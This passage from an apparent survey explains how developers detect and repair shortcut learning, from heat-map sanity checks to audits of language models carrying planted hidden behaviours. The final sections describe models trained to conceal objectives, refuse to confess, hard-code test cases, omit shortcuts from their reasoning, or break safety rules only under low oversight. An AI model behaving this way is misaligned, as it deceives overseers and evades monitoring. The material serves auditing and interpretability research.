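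Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the run to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Models may differ in how easily they learn to leave things out of their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro could do this before there was a benchmark for it.

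### When stated reasoning is useful evidence

Reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut can still be evidence that the model didn't use one, and this evidence is stronger the more often the model mentions the shortcuts it takes. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 20% of its answers and never mentions one it hasn't taken. If a developer reads one answer and finds no mention, the chance that the model took a shortcut is still 20% if it never mentions its shortcuts, but close to zero if it almost always does.

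| If the model mentioned its shortcuts as often as in | Rate of mention | Chance that this answer used one |
|---|---|---|
| The hiring study | 0% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to questions with hints | 25% | 16% |
| Google's run, at the end | 63.6% | 8% |
| Google's run, at the start | 88.8% | 3% |

If a model mentions a shortcut in only 25% of the answers that use it, reasoning that doesn't mention the shortcut is almost no evidence that a single answer avoided it. But a developer can still discover the shortcut by reading many answers. Among 100 such answers, about 20 would involve the shortcut, and the chance that at least one of those mentions it is over 99%. The developer can then measure how often the model uses the shortcut by other means, such as adding and removing the cue. Reading answers doesn't work when the model never mentions the cause, as in the hiring decisions,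 where only swapping the names revealed it.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning is more faithful when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer, as in a long calculation. A model can judge a CV without any written steps and produce a plausible reason afterwards. To test whether an answer depends on the steps, a developer can insert a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the final answer changes in line with the mistake, it depends on the steps. If it stays the same, the steps may not have affected it, although the model may also have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

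Models may need written steps less often as they improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that read the activations directly. Such a monitor could catch a shortcut the model never mentions, if someone has identified the activations that go with it.

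## Repairing a model after the diagnosis

A developer who knows that a model relies on a shortcut still has to decide where to intervene. Some repairs suit one kind of fault. Examples include removing CLIP's text-sensitive feature maps, switching off gender features in a profession classifier, and changing a network's strides and padding. Other repairs apply more widely and change the training data, the loss, a direction in the activations, or the last layer.

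### Changing the data

The simplest repair is to delete every training image that contains the shortcut and retrain the model. The developer needs to know which images contain it, and the model can no longer learn anything else from those images. If nearly every image of a class contains the shortcut, too few remain for the model to learn that class.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, also tried adding the shortcut to images of every class, so that it no longer predicts any of them. Adding is easier than removing, because the pixels beneath an opaque watermark are lost. In one test, they coloured a fifth of the training images of a single handwritten digit. Some of the resulting networks classified only 10% of test digits correctly when all of them had that colour. After further training with a fifth of the images of every digit coloured, accuracy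 on the coloured test digits rose to nearly the 99% that the networks scored on ordinary ones. On ImageNet photographs, the method helped with a jigsaw pattern that covers many pictures of puzzles, but made almost no difference for a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks.

Software can also generate the missing images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares several repairs, including counterfactual knowledge distillation. In this method, an image generator changes each training image just enough to flip the model's answer, and a teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed. For example, if darkening a watermark switches the model's answer to "smiling" but the face still isn't smiling, the altered image is added to the training data with the label "not smiling". Nobody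 has to label the shortcut, but the developer has to train an image generator, and four altered versions of each of 1,000 images require 4,000 judgements.

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) leaves the images unchanged and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Each group is a combination of class and shortcut, such as "not smiling, dark watermark". The method needs a group label for every training and validation image. It can fail when a large network memorises the few images in a rare group without learning a better rule.

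### Penalising the explanation

A developer can also keep the data and change what training rewards. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty for relying on parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant:

$$L=L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}}+\lambda_2\|\theta\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{answers}}=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log p_{nk},\qquad L_{\text{reasons}}=\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\Big(\sum_k\frac{\partial\log p_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2$$

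Here $n$ counts the images, $k$ the classes and $d$ the pixels.

- $L_{\text{answers}}$ is the usual loss for classifiers. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $p_{nk}$ is the predicted probability, so the term is small when the correct class gets a high probability.
- $L_{\text{reasons}}$ uses a mask $A$, in which $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ of image $n$ should not matter. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities would change with that pixel. Squaring it makes any dependence costly, whichever way it points.
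- The last term is ordinary weight decay.

Ross and colleagues penalise large gradients in the parts of the input that the model should ignore. They do not require large gradients elsewhere, because even a relevant pixel should have a small gradient when the model is far from changing its answer.

One test of the loss used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 55% on this test. When trained with the loss and masks marking the squares, the same network scored about 96%, its usual accuracy on clean digits. In a simpler task, masks for 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, were enough to change the rule the network used, as long as every training batch contained some of those images.

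The penalty strength, $\lambda_1$, is hard to choose. Developers usually pick such settings by validation accuracy, but this favours a weak penalty if the validation images also contain the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In their test, setting $\lambda_1$ wrong by a factor of ten did little harm.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (*Interpretations are Useful*, 2019) applied a different penalty to photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. Drawing masks by hand for thousands of photographs would be a lot of work, so the researchers used software that divided each photograph into regions and marked those whose colour differed strongly from typical white skin. This rule would presumably need changing for patients with darker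 skin.

The CDEP method splits the model's output into a part due to the marked region and a remainder, and penalises the first part. The table gives results on test photographs without patches. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, and F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score.

| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.56 |
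| Standard, after deleting photographs with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

CDEP did best, but deleting the photographs with patches achieved half of CDEP's gain in AUC and slightly more than half of its gain in F1. Deletion did little harm here because benign photographs outnumbered malignant ones by more than eight to one. The comparison also disadvantaged the gradient penalty, whose memory use forced the researchers to train with small batches and prevented a wider search for good settings. Gradient penalties require the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles memory use, while CDEP adds only a small constant amount. None of the test photographs showed the most dangerous case, a malignant lesion with a patch beside it.

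A mask can't separate a shortcut from the object when both occupy the same pixels. Rieger and colleagues tested this case by giving each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 its own colour in the training images and inverting the colours in the test images. Test accuracy was 0.2% with the gradient penalty and 31.0% with CDEP, which they set to penalise the contribution of single pixels. Even the higher figure is far from a solution.

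### Suppressing a direction in the activations

When a shortcut has no fixed place in the image, the developer may be able to find it as a direction inside the network. The method of Anders and colleagues, Class Artifact Compensation, starts from two sets of images of the same class, one with the shortcut and one without. As in TCAV, a linear classifier supplies a concept direction $v$ in one layer, here scaled to length 1. An extra step after that layer then changes every activation vector $a$ to

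$$a'=a-(v\cdot a-v\cdot z)\,v$$

where $z$ is the average over the images without the shortcut. This is the operation that Karvonen and Marks used on hiring decisions, except that it moves every image to the clean average and not to the midpoint between the groups. If sticking plasters correspond to the first coordinate and clean images average 1 there, a photograph with activations (6, 2) becomes (1, 2). A clean photograph at (1, 3) stays the same.

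This projective version needs no retraining. A variant adds the shortcut's direction to random training examples, much like pasting a watermark into examples from every class, and then retrains the later layers.

For skin lesions, the researchers first added the direction for coloured plasters to the activations of every image. The average probability of the true class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the probability of a harmless mole rose from 0.51 to 0.94. The projection brought both back to within 0.01 of their original values. This is weak evidence of a repair, because the projection removes the same direction the test had added. The heat maps are more informative, because they showed less relevance on real plasters and more on the lesions.

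The projection removes everything that lies along $v$, whether or not it belongs to the shortcut. In a classifier of men's and women's faces, Anders and colleagues tried to suppress shirt collars, which the network associated with men. The projection also suppressed visible ears, probably because ears often appeared in the photographs with collars. The researchers estimated $v$ only from photographs of men, since few women in the data wore collars, and the projection did not reliably reduce the collar's relevance for women. Overall accuracy also fell.

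A later variant, Right Reason ClArC, retrains the network with an added penalty, $(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v)^2$, which is high when moving along the direction $v$ would change the output. The developer can apply the penalty to selected classes, which helps if a feature is a shortcut for one class and valid evidence for another.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have learned the right features but given them too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this with pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst, such as water birds on land.

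| Training birds on their usual background | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks in the last two rows relied on the background when there was one, yet they recognised the birds almost as well without it. The repair therefore refits only the last layer, as a logistic regression, on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. For large ImageNet networks, this takes minutes on one graphics processor. Whoever makes the repair has to supply group labels for the balanced dataset, preferably with images that the network has not trained on.

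The repair fails if the right features never reach the last layer. In another test, the top half of each image showed a 0 or a 1 and the bottom half a car or a truck. When the digit always matched the label, Kirichenko and colleagues could not accurately tell cars from trucks using the network's final features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

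### A comparison with very few counterexamples

Papers that introduce repairs often test them with hundreds of images that lack the usual shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested repairs with far fewer such images. For four of their five datasets, they used 800 training and 200 validation images, with a shortcut that matched the label 98% of the time, so each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The fifth dataset, microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, kept its natural imbalance and had at least 93 training images per group.

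All the repairs started from the same faulty networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with correct group labels given to the methods that need them. The average in the last row also includes four versions of the datasets in which only one class had a skewed shortcut.

| Task (shortcut) | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Direction penalty | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
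| Bright or dark square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Tumour tissue (hospital's colours) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Follicle stage (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| **Average of all nine versions** | **22%** | **36%** | **48%** | **48%** | **61%** | **63%** |

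Generated images and the direction penalty performed best. Delzer and Bender conclude that repairs based on explanations generally beat the others, but Group DRO, which uses no explanations, matched the projection on this measure. But on the other version of the tumour data, generated images lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. The researchers could not find the cause because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the generated tissue looked right.

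Some of the ranking reflects the set-up. The teacher for the generated images was a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert and provided information that the other methods lacked. Bender also helped invent the generated-image method. Last-layer retraining had to reuse training images, against its inventors' advice. In most cases, the faulty network already classified all 32 of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and there was almost nothing left to learn. On the follicle data, with more images and an initial accuracy of 81.6%, last-layer retraining did best. The study did not include the pixel-based penalties of Ross and Rieger.

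Having only two validation images per rare group made it hard to choose between repaired models. A model that gets 30% of a rare group right will classify both images correctly 9% of the time, so a developer who tries 50 such models can expect four or five to do so. This problem affected the projection and the direction penalty most because they have many settings to try. For one version of the hair data, selecting by validation accuracy placed the projection after the first layer, although placing it after the sixth worked best on the test set.

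It is also optimistic to assume that the group labels are correct. When the researchers used SpRAy to find the groups, they got no usable labels for four of the nine versions. For smiling faces, only 20% of the images assigned to one rare group belonged there, and worst-group accuracy with the direction penalty fell from 32.6% to 12.6%. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew most of the groups by hand on a plot of the heat maps.

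### A clean heat map with the same fault

A penalty on the explanation can succeed on its own terms and leave the shortcut in use. Suppose a horse detector computes (tag + horse)/2, like one of the earlier toy models. All the tagged photographs in the training data show horses. The developer masks the tags and adds a gradient penalty, and training could then arrive at either of two models:

| Model | Gradient for the tag, photograph with both | Output: horse only | Output: tag only |
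|---|---|---|---|
| Before: (tag + horse)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False repair: min(1, tag + horse) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Real repair: horse | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both new models fit the training data perfectly, receive no penalty and leave the tag blank on a gradient heat map. But the false repair is worse than the original, because a tag alone now produces the full score. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be zero far from the point where a model changes its answer. Anders and colleagues cite work in which researchers manipulated models to produce arbitrary heat maps without changing their predictions, and conclude that penalties in the loss do not guarantee a real correction. Integrated gradients would reveal the false repair in this example by giving the tag 0.5, but a zero from that method doesn't prove that the output is independent of the tag either.

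### When another shortcut takes over

A model can also switch to another shortcut after a repair completely removes the first. Suppose a test set has 100 photographs with horses and 100 without. Of the horse photographs, 95 have a tag and 90 show a fence, while the photographs without horses have neither. Recognising the animal's shape gives the right answer 90% of the time. The table shows how three rules would score on the original photographs, with tags randomly reassigned, and with both tags and fences randomly reassigned.

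| Rule | Original | Random tags | Random tags and fences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 97.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Fence | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Once a penalty stops the model from using the tag, relying on the fence is the most accurate rule left. A developer who checks only whether the model still uses the tag will see a score of 95% and consider the model repaired.

Ross and colleagues deliberately made a network switch from one rule to another. They created small coloured images that could be classified either by their corners or by three pixels in the top row. The network always learned the corner rule first, but learned the other when they penalised it for relying on the corners. To search for alternative models, they suggest that a developer train a model, penalise whatever it relied on most, train another, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.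 An expert then picks the model with the best reasons for its predictions. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy without any masks, though some later models went back to relying on the squares.

In data about people, other features can often stand in for the one that the developer removes. Rieger and colleagues trained networks to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data and measured the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the network would have sent to prison. The rate was 47% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. Removing race from the inputs changed these rates only to 44% and 23%, because the groups also differ in other features, such as age. Training the network to use race, so that it could take these differences into account, lowered them to 39% and 20%.

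The developer can detect both problems by testing the repaired model as if it were new. The developer adds the old shortcut to images that lack it, removes it from images that have it, and compares the outputs. The next steps are to compute new explanations, look for cues that have gained importance, and measure worst-group accuracy on images in which neither the old cue nor the new ones predict the label. Images from another source may expose cues that nobody has thought of. If the shortcut is a tag or a watermark, pasting it into a few hundred pictures also makes up for the shortage of rare examples. A shortcut such as gender is much harder to edit in or out, so the developer may have to collect more photographs of blond men.

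## Tests with planted faults and with human users

Explanations can expose faults, as they did with the tag in the horse photographs and the markers on the X-rays. But we can't tell from such cases how often explanations miss a fault, because researchers can't report faults they didn't notice. To measure this, researchers plant a fault in a model and check whether an explanation method finds it.

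Tests with planted faults also need clean models for comparison. Suppose 10 out of 100 models rely on a hospital tag, and a method marks the tag in 9 of those 10. If the method also marks the tag in 45 of the 90 clean models, only 9 of the 54 models with a marked tag are faulty, or about 17%.

### Networks with random weights

The crudest way to plant a fault is to destroy what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the heat maps after each step. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a lot. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels, then compared the maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

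One of their measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), recurs in later studies. For the same patch in two maps $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(A,B)=\frac{2ab+c}{a^2+b^2+c}\times\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A,B)+k}{\text{var}(A)+\text{var}(B)+k}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the average values in the two patches, var is the variance, and $c$ and $k$ are constants. The covariance, cov, is positive when the two patches tend to be high in the same places. Identical maps score 1, and unrelated noise scores close to 0.

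Plain gradients and GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided BackProp, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original map. A developer who looked only at the outline could think the map came from a working network.

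Passing such a check proves little, although failing it is a bad sign. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because two independent noise maps have zero covariance. They also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers filter out the surface of a lake, the random layers above them can't respond to it either. When they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided BackProp did better than plain gradients. The result of a check also depends on the task. Guided BackProp passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. The checks are therefore a poor way to rank methods, and a developer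 who wants to know whether a method finds shortcuts or wrong labels has to plant some and test whether the method reveals them.

### Four planted faults

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps from 15 attribution methods on an example of each fault in their scheme. For the two data faults, they trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs.

Researchers trained a network on pictures in which they had pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown only sky or bamboo, the network was 97% accurate, which confirms that it had learned the backgrounds. For each explanation method, the researchers made a reference map from the background alone, with the animal's area blank. The methods' heat maps had similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 with these references, and the researchers concluded that heat maps can diagnose reliance on the background.

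The result is weaker than it looks because each reference came from the same method, so a method that merely outlines whatever is in the picture would match it too. Guided BackProp scored 0.82, almost the same as plain gradients at 0.83. With a simpler reference that put all the weight on the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

**Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared the map for a mislabelled picture with the map from a network that had learned the same picture with its correct label. Similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all methods, so the maps gave almost no sign of the error. A network trained to label a particular dog as a bird may still use the dog's pixels, which would explain the similarity. Influence scores suit this fault better because they rank the training examples.

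In VGG-16, a larger network, resetting the weights of the upper layers barely changed the maps from several methods that alter the backward pass. These methods included Guided BackProp, some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, and the projection that Zeiler and Fergus used to look for aliasing.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** The researchers gave small pictures of clothes to networks trained on other data. The gradient maps from a network trained on handwritten digits could look to a person like those from a network trained on clothes (their similarity was 0.70), but the correlation between the two rankings of pixels by importance was only 0.001.

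The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). SmoothGrad, one of the three heat map methods, averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.

| Median rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
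|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers also rejected models with a reset top layer and models given unfamiliar breeds. They relied mainly on the predicted labels in every case except the background shortcut. With the shortcut, most reported that the map didn't highlight what they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model. People who can recognise a dog's breed don't much need a heat map to spot a wrong answer. They might rely on the maps more for X-rays, where they can't judge the answer themselves.

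### Known and unknown signals

The 2020 test measured whether maps marked a background that the researchers already suspected, but developers usually start without knowing what to suspect. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore tested the two situations separately. They planted three signals, each tied to one class: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. The models judged bone age from hand X-rays, arthritis from knee X-rays, and dog breed from photographs.

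To confirm that a model had learned a signal $c$ for class $j$, they used an intervention test, which they call the spurious score:

$$\text{score}=P\big(f(x+c)=j\ \big|\ f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here $x+c$ is the image with the signal added, and $f$ gives the predicted class. If a model puts 100 untagged X-rays in other classes, and adding the tag moves 90 of them to the tag's class, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85, and clean if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

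They then compared heat maps in four ways, with SSIM as the measure:

- **Known signal**: the faulty model's map of a tagged image against an ideal map that marks only the tag. High is good.
- **Unknown signal**: the faulty model's map of an untagged image against the clean model's map of the same image. Low is good, because a difference could alert a developer who has never seen the tag.
- **False alarm**: the clean model's map of a tagged image against the faulty model's. Low is good.
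- **False alarm against the ideal**: the clean model's map of a tagged image against the ideal map. Low is good.

The first three columns of the table give the range for gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and the last column gives Guided BackProp's range over the three tasks.

| Similarity, tag | Hands | Knees | Dogs | Guided BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
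| Unknown signal | 0.35–0.39 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
| False alarm against the ideal | 0.46–0.56 | 0.41–0.48 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |

The heat maps marked a known tag, but they scored little better for faulty models than for clean ones. For plain gradients on dog images, the clean model's maps were even closer to the ideal tag-only map (0.76) than the faulty model's (0.71). The measure may partly explain this, since the ideal map is blank outside the tag and any mostly blank map will resemble it. Still, a developer shouldn't treat a marked tag as evidence that the model uses it. Guided BackProp had the best scores for known signals, probably because it outlines the letters of a tag in any model. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

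Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps don't alert anyone to an unknown tag. This is probably right, but their similarity values for unknown signals don't establish it. On their own scale, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so the faulty and clean models' maps did differ for three of the four methods. They didn't compare two clean models, and maps can also differ between equally accurate networks, as those of the electrocardiogram networks did. A developer therefore couldn't tell whether a difference came from a fault or from ordinary variation, and would rarely have a certified clean model to compare with.

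Two other kinds of explanation had the same limit. TCAV, the test for named concepts, exposed the tag and the stripes but not the blur when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms. When they tested only ordinary concepts, its scores for faulty and clean models did not differ significantly. Influence functions could reveal all three signals, but only if the developer first picked an image containing the signal. More of the top-ranked training images for that image then contained the signal if the model was faulty.

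### What 200 people made of the explanations

The 2022 study also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Each participant saw dog-breed predictions with one kind of explanation or none, and rated on the same five-point scale whether to recommend the model. The researchers told one group, but not the other, that the model might rely on spurious signals.

| Median rating | Uninformed: clean | Uninformed: faulty | Informed: clean | Informed: faulty |
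|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No method led uninformed participants to reject the faulty model, and only TCAV led informed participants to reject it. SmoothGrad and TCAV still lowered uninformed participants' ratings of the faulty model from 4 to 3 without lowering their ratings of the clean one. Influence functions made participants equally doubtful about both. TCAV may have done best because it gives a score for a named concept, so informed participants can check the concept they already suspect. Small differences in this table deserve little weight, though, because informed participants who saw no explanation rated the faulty model above the clean one.

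### A classifier in place of the human

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to the measures behind these findings. The measures use different units for heat maps, concepts and training examples, so scores can't be compared across the three. The measures can also fail to separate good explanations from worthless ones. When Cardozo and colleagues drew artificial heat maps for a planted stripe, perfect maps scored 1.00 on the known-signal measure and random noise scored 0.965.

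The Explainer Divergence Score is meant to measure how much information an explanation contains about a planted fault. The test used 100 faulty and 100 clean networks for each planted signal. A classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then used to predict whether explanations from the remaining 60 came from a faulty or a clean network. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. The images were simple computer-drawn shapes, flat in the dSprites dataset and solid in 3dshapes, and the signals were a square, a stripe and noise. "Unaffected images" lack the signal and belong to classes it was never tied to.

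| Explanation | dSprites: all images | dSprites: unaffected images | 3dshapes: all images | 3dshapes: unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 59–69% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| TracIn (training examples) | 80–89% | 71–86% | 68–87% | 62–84% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 58–65% | 57–72% | 56–64% |

The classifier could identify a faulty network from heat maps of images unrelated to the fault. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that a person looking at the same maps would see no obvious sign of the fault.

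This result doesn't refute the 2022 finding about unknown signals, because the classifier was trained on 70 networks with exactly the same planted signal, all correctly labelled as faulty. A developer who could supply such a collection would already know what to look for. A fairer test would be to train the classifier on networks with squares and stripes and test it on networks with noise. The scores do show that the heat maps contain the information, so people may fail to use heat maps partly because of how software presents them.

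### Practitioners at work

Participants in both Adebayo studies saw a fixed set of explanations. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues instead gave 18 machine learning practitioners an interactive tool and an hour to examine a classifier of ten bird species. The tool combined heat maps, lists of named features such as "cactus", a table of which species the model confused, and a search function.

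The researchers planted faults in the data. Every training picture of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training picture did, so the model failed on woodpeckers without a cactus. Hooded mergansers appeared on water in both the training and test pictures, so the model got them right by relying on the water.

Two-thirds of the practitioners succeeded at finding faults, and participants found 3.5 on average, with a suitable repair for each. These figures somewhat overstate the tool's usefulness, because the researchers steered the discussion to four specific failures later in each session and had no comparison group working without explanations. Some participants with little experience of image models didn't know where to start, and three experienced ones found fewer than two faults because the tool didn't fit how they normally worked.

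Participants started from the model's errors and generally didn't consider faults behind its correct answers, such as its reliance on the water, unless the researchers nudged them. But a test score already shows that a model makes errors, so explanations matter most when it makes none. Some participants also assumed that the features a heat map marked were sound if the prediction was correct, and dismissed them if it was wrong. One decided from a few pictures that the model relied too much on colour for most species, found more pictures that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking.

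### Audits of language models

For language models, the planted fault is usually a hidden behaviour. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed objective, getting high scores from the reward models that rate answers during training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. The teams could use several techniques, including sparse autoencoders. With only one model and four teams, the audit can't show which technique led to the successes, and the same people can't repeat the search once they know the answer.

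Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and replaced the human teams with an AI agent. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour through example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

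| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with a helper model that writes many prompts | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's turns, with the same kind of helper | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of the model's answer, with the same kind of helper | 51.6% |
| These three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing the activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

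None of the best tools examines the model's internals. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about four points. Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 in 16 runs, but two of the helper tools raised them to 15.

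The agent often failed to use helpful evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the test cases, the autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic coding questions. The honesty tool made models report misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The scoring also ignores false alarms, which the 2022 heat-map study's method would have detected. An agent with ten guesses loses no points for nine false alarms, and the set contains no models without a planted fault.

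Better tools have since changed the ranking. An improved honesty tool in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found 83–91% of the behaviours in the models trained on documents, compared with 42–44% for the agent without steering. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report behaviours they have learned, outperformed all earlier tools on the benchmark. Internal tools can therefore beat plain questioning by a wide margin, at least for behaviours planted in this way.

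### How the planting affects the result

Failing to find a planted behaviour only counts against a tool if the model actually shows that behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller models from the same benchmark against criteria set in advance. Each had to show its planted behaviour in over half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

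The way a quirk is trained into a model also affects how easily tools can find it, even when the behaviour is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to instil three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any conversation about the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tested four tools that examine a model's internals. For most combinations of quirk and tool, the quirk was substantially easier to find in some versions than in others. Quirks worked into a model's original preference training were often harder to find than those added afterwards, and quirks learned by imitating another model were usually much harder still. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

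Many benchmarks plant the fault after ordinary training with a narrow set of examples, which may leave unusually clear traces inside the model. High scores on these benchmarks could therefore overstate how well the tools would find a fault that arose in ordinary training.

### Asking the model or reading its activations

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied when it helps to look inside a model rather than question it. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules that used one to four of ten listed facts. For example, a rule might be to violate a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation that cited other facts, and some were not trained to explain their rule.

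An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, plus one further source of information, and had to predict the rest. The most that an internal tool can add has a limit:

$$0\le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^*(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

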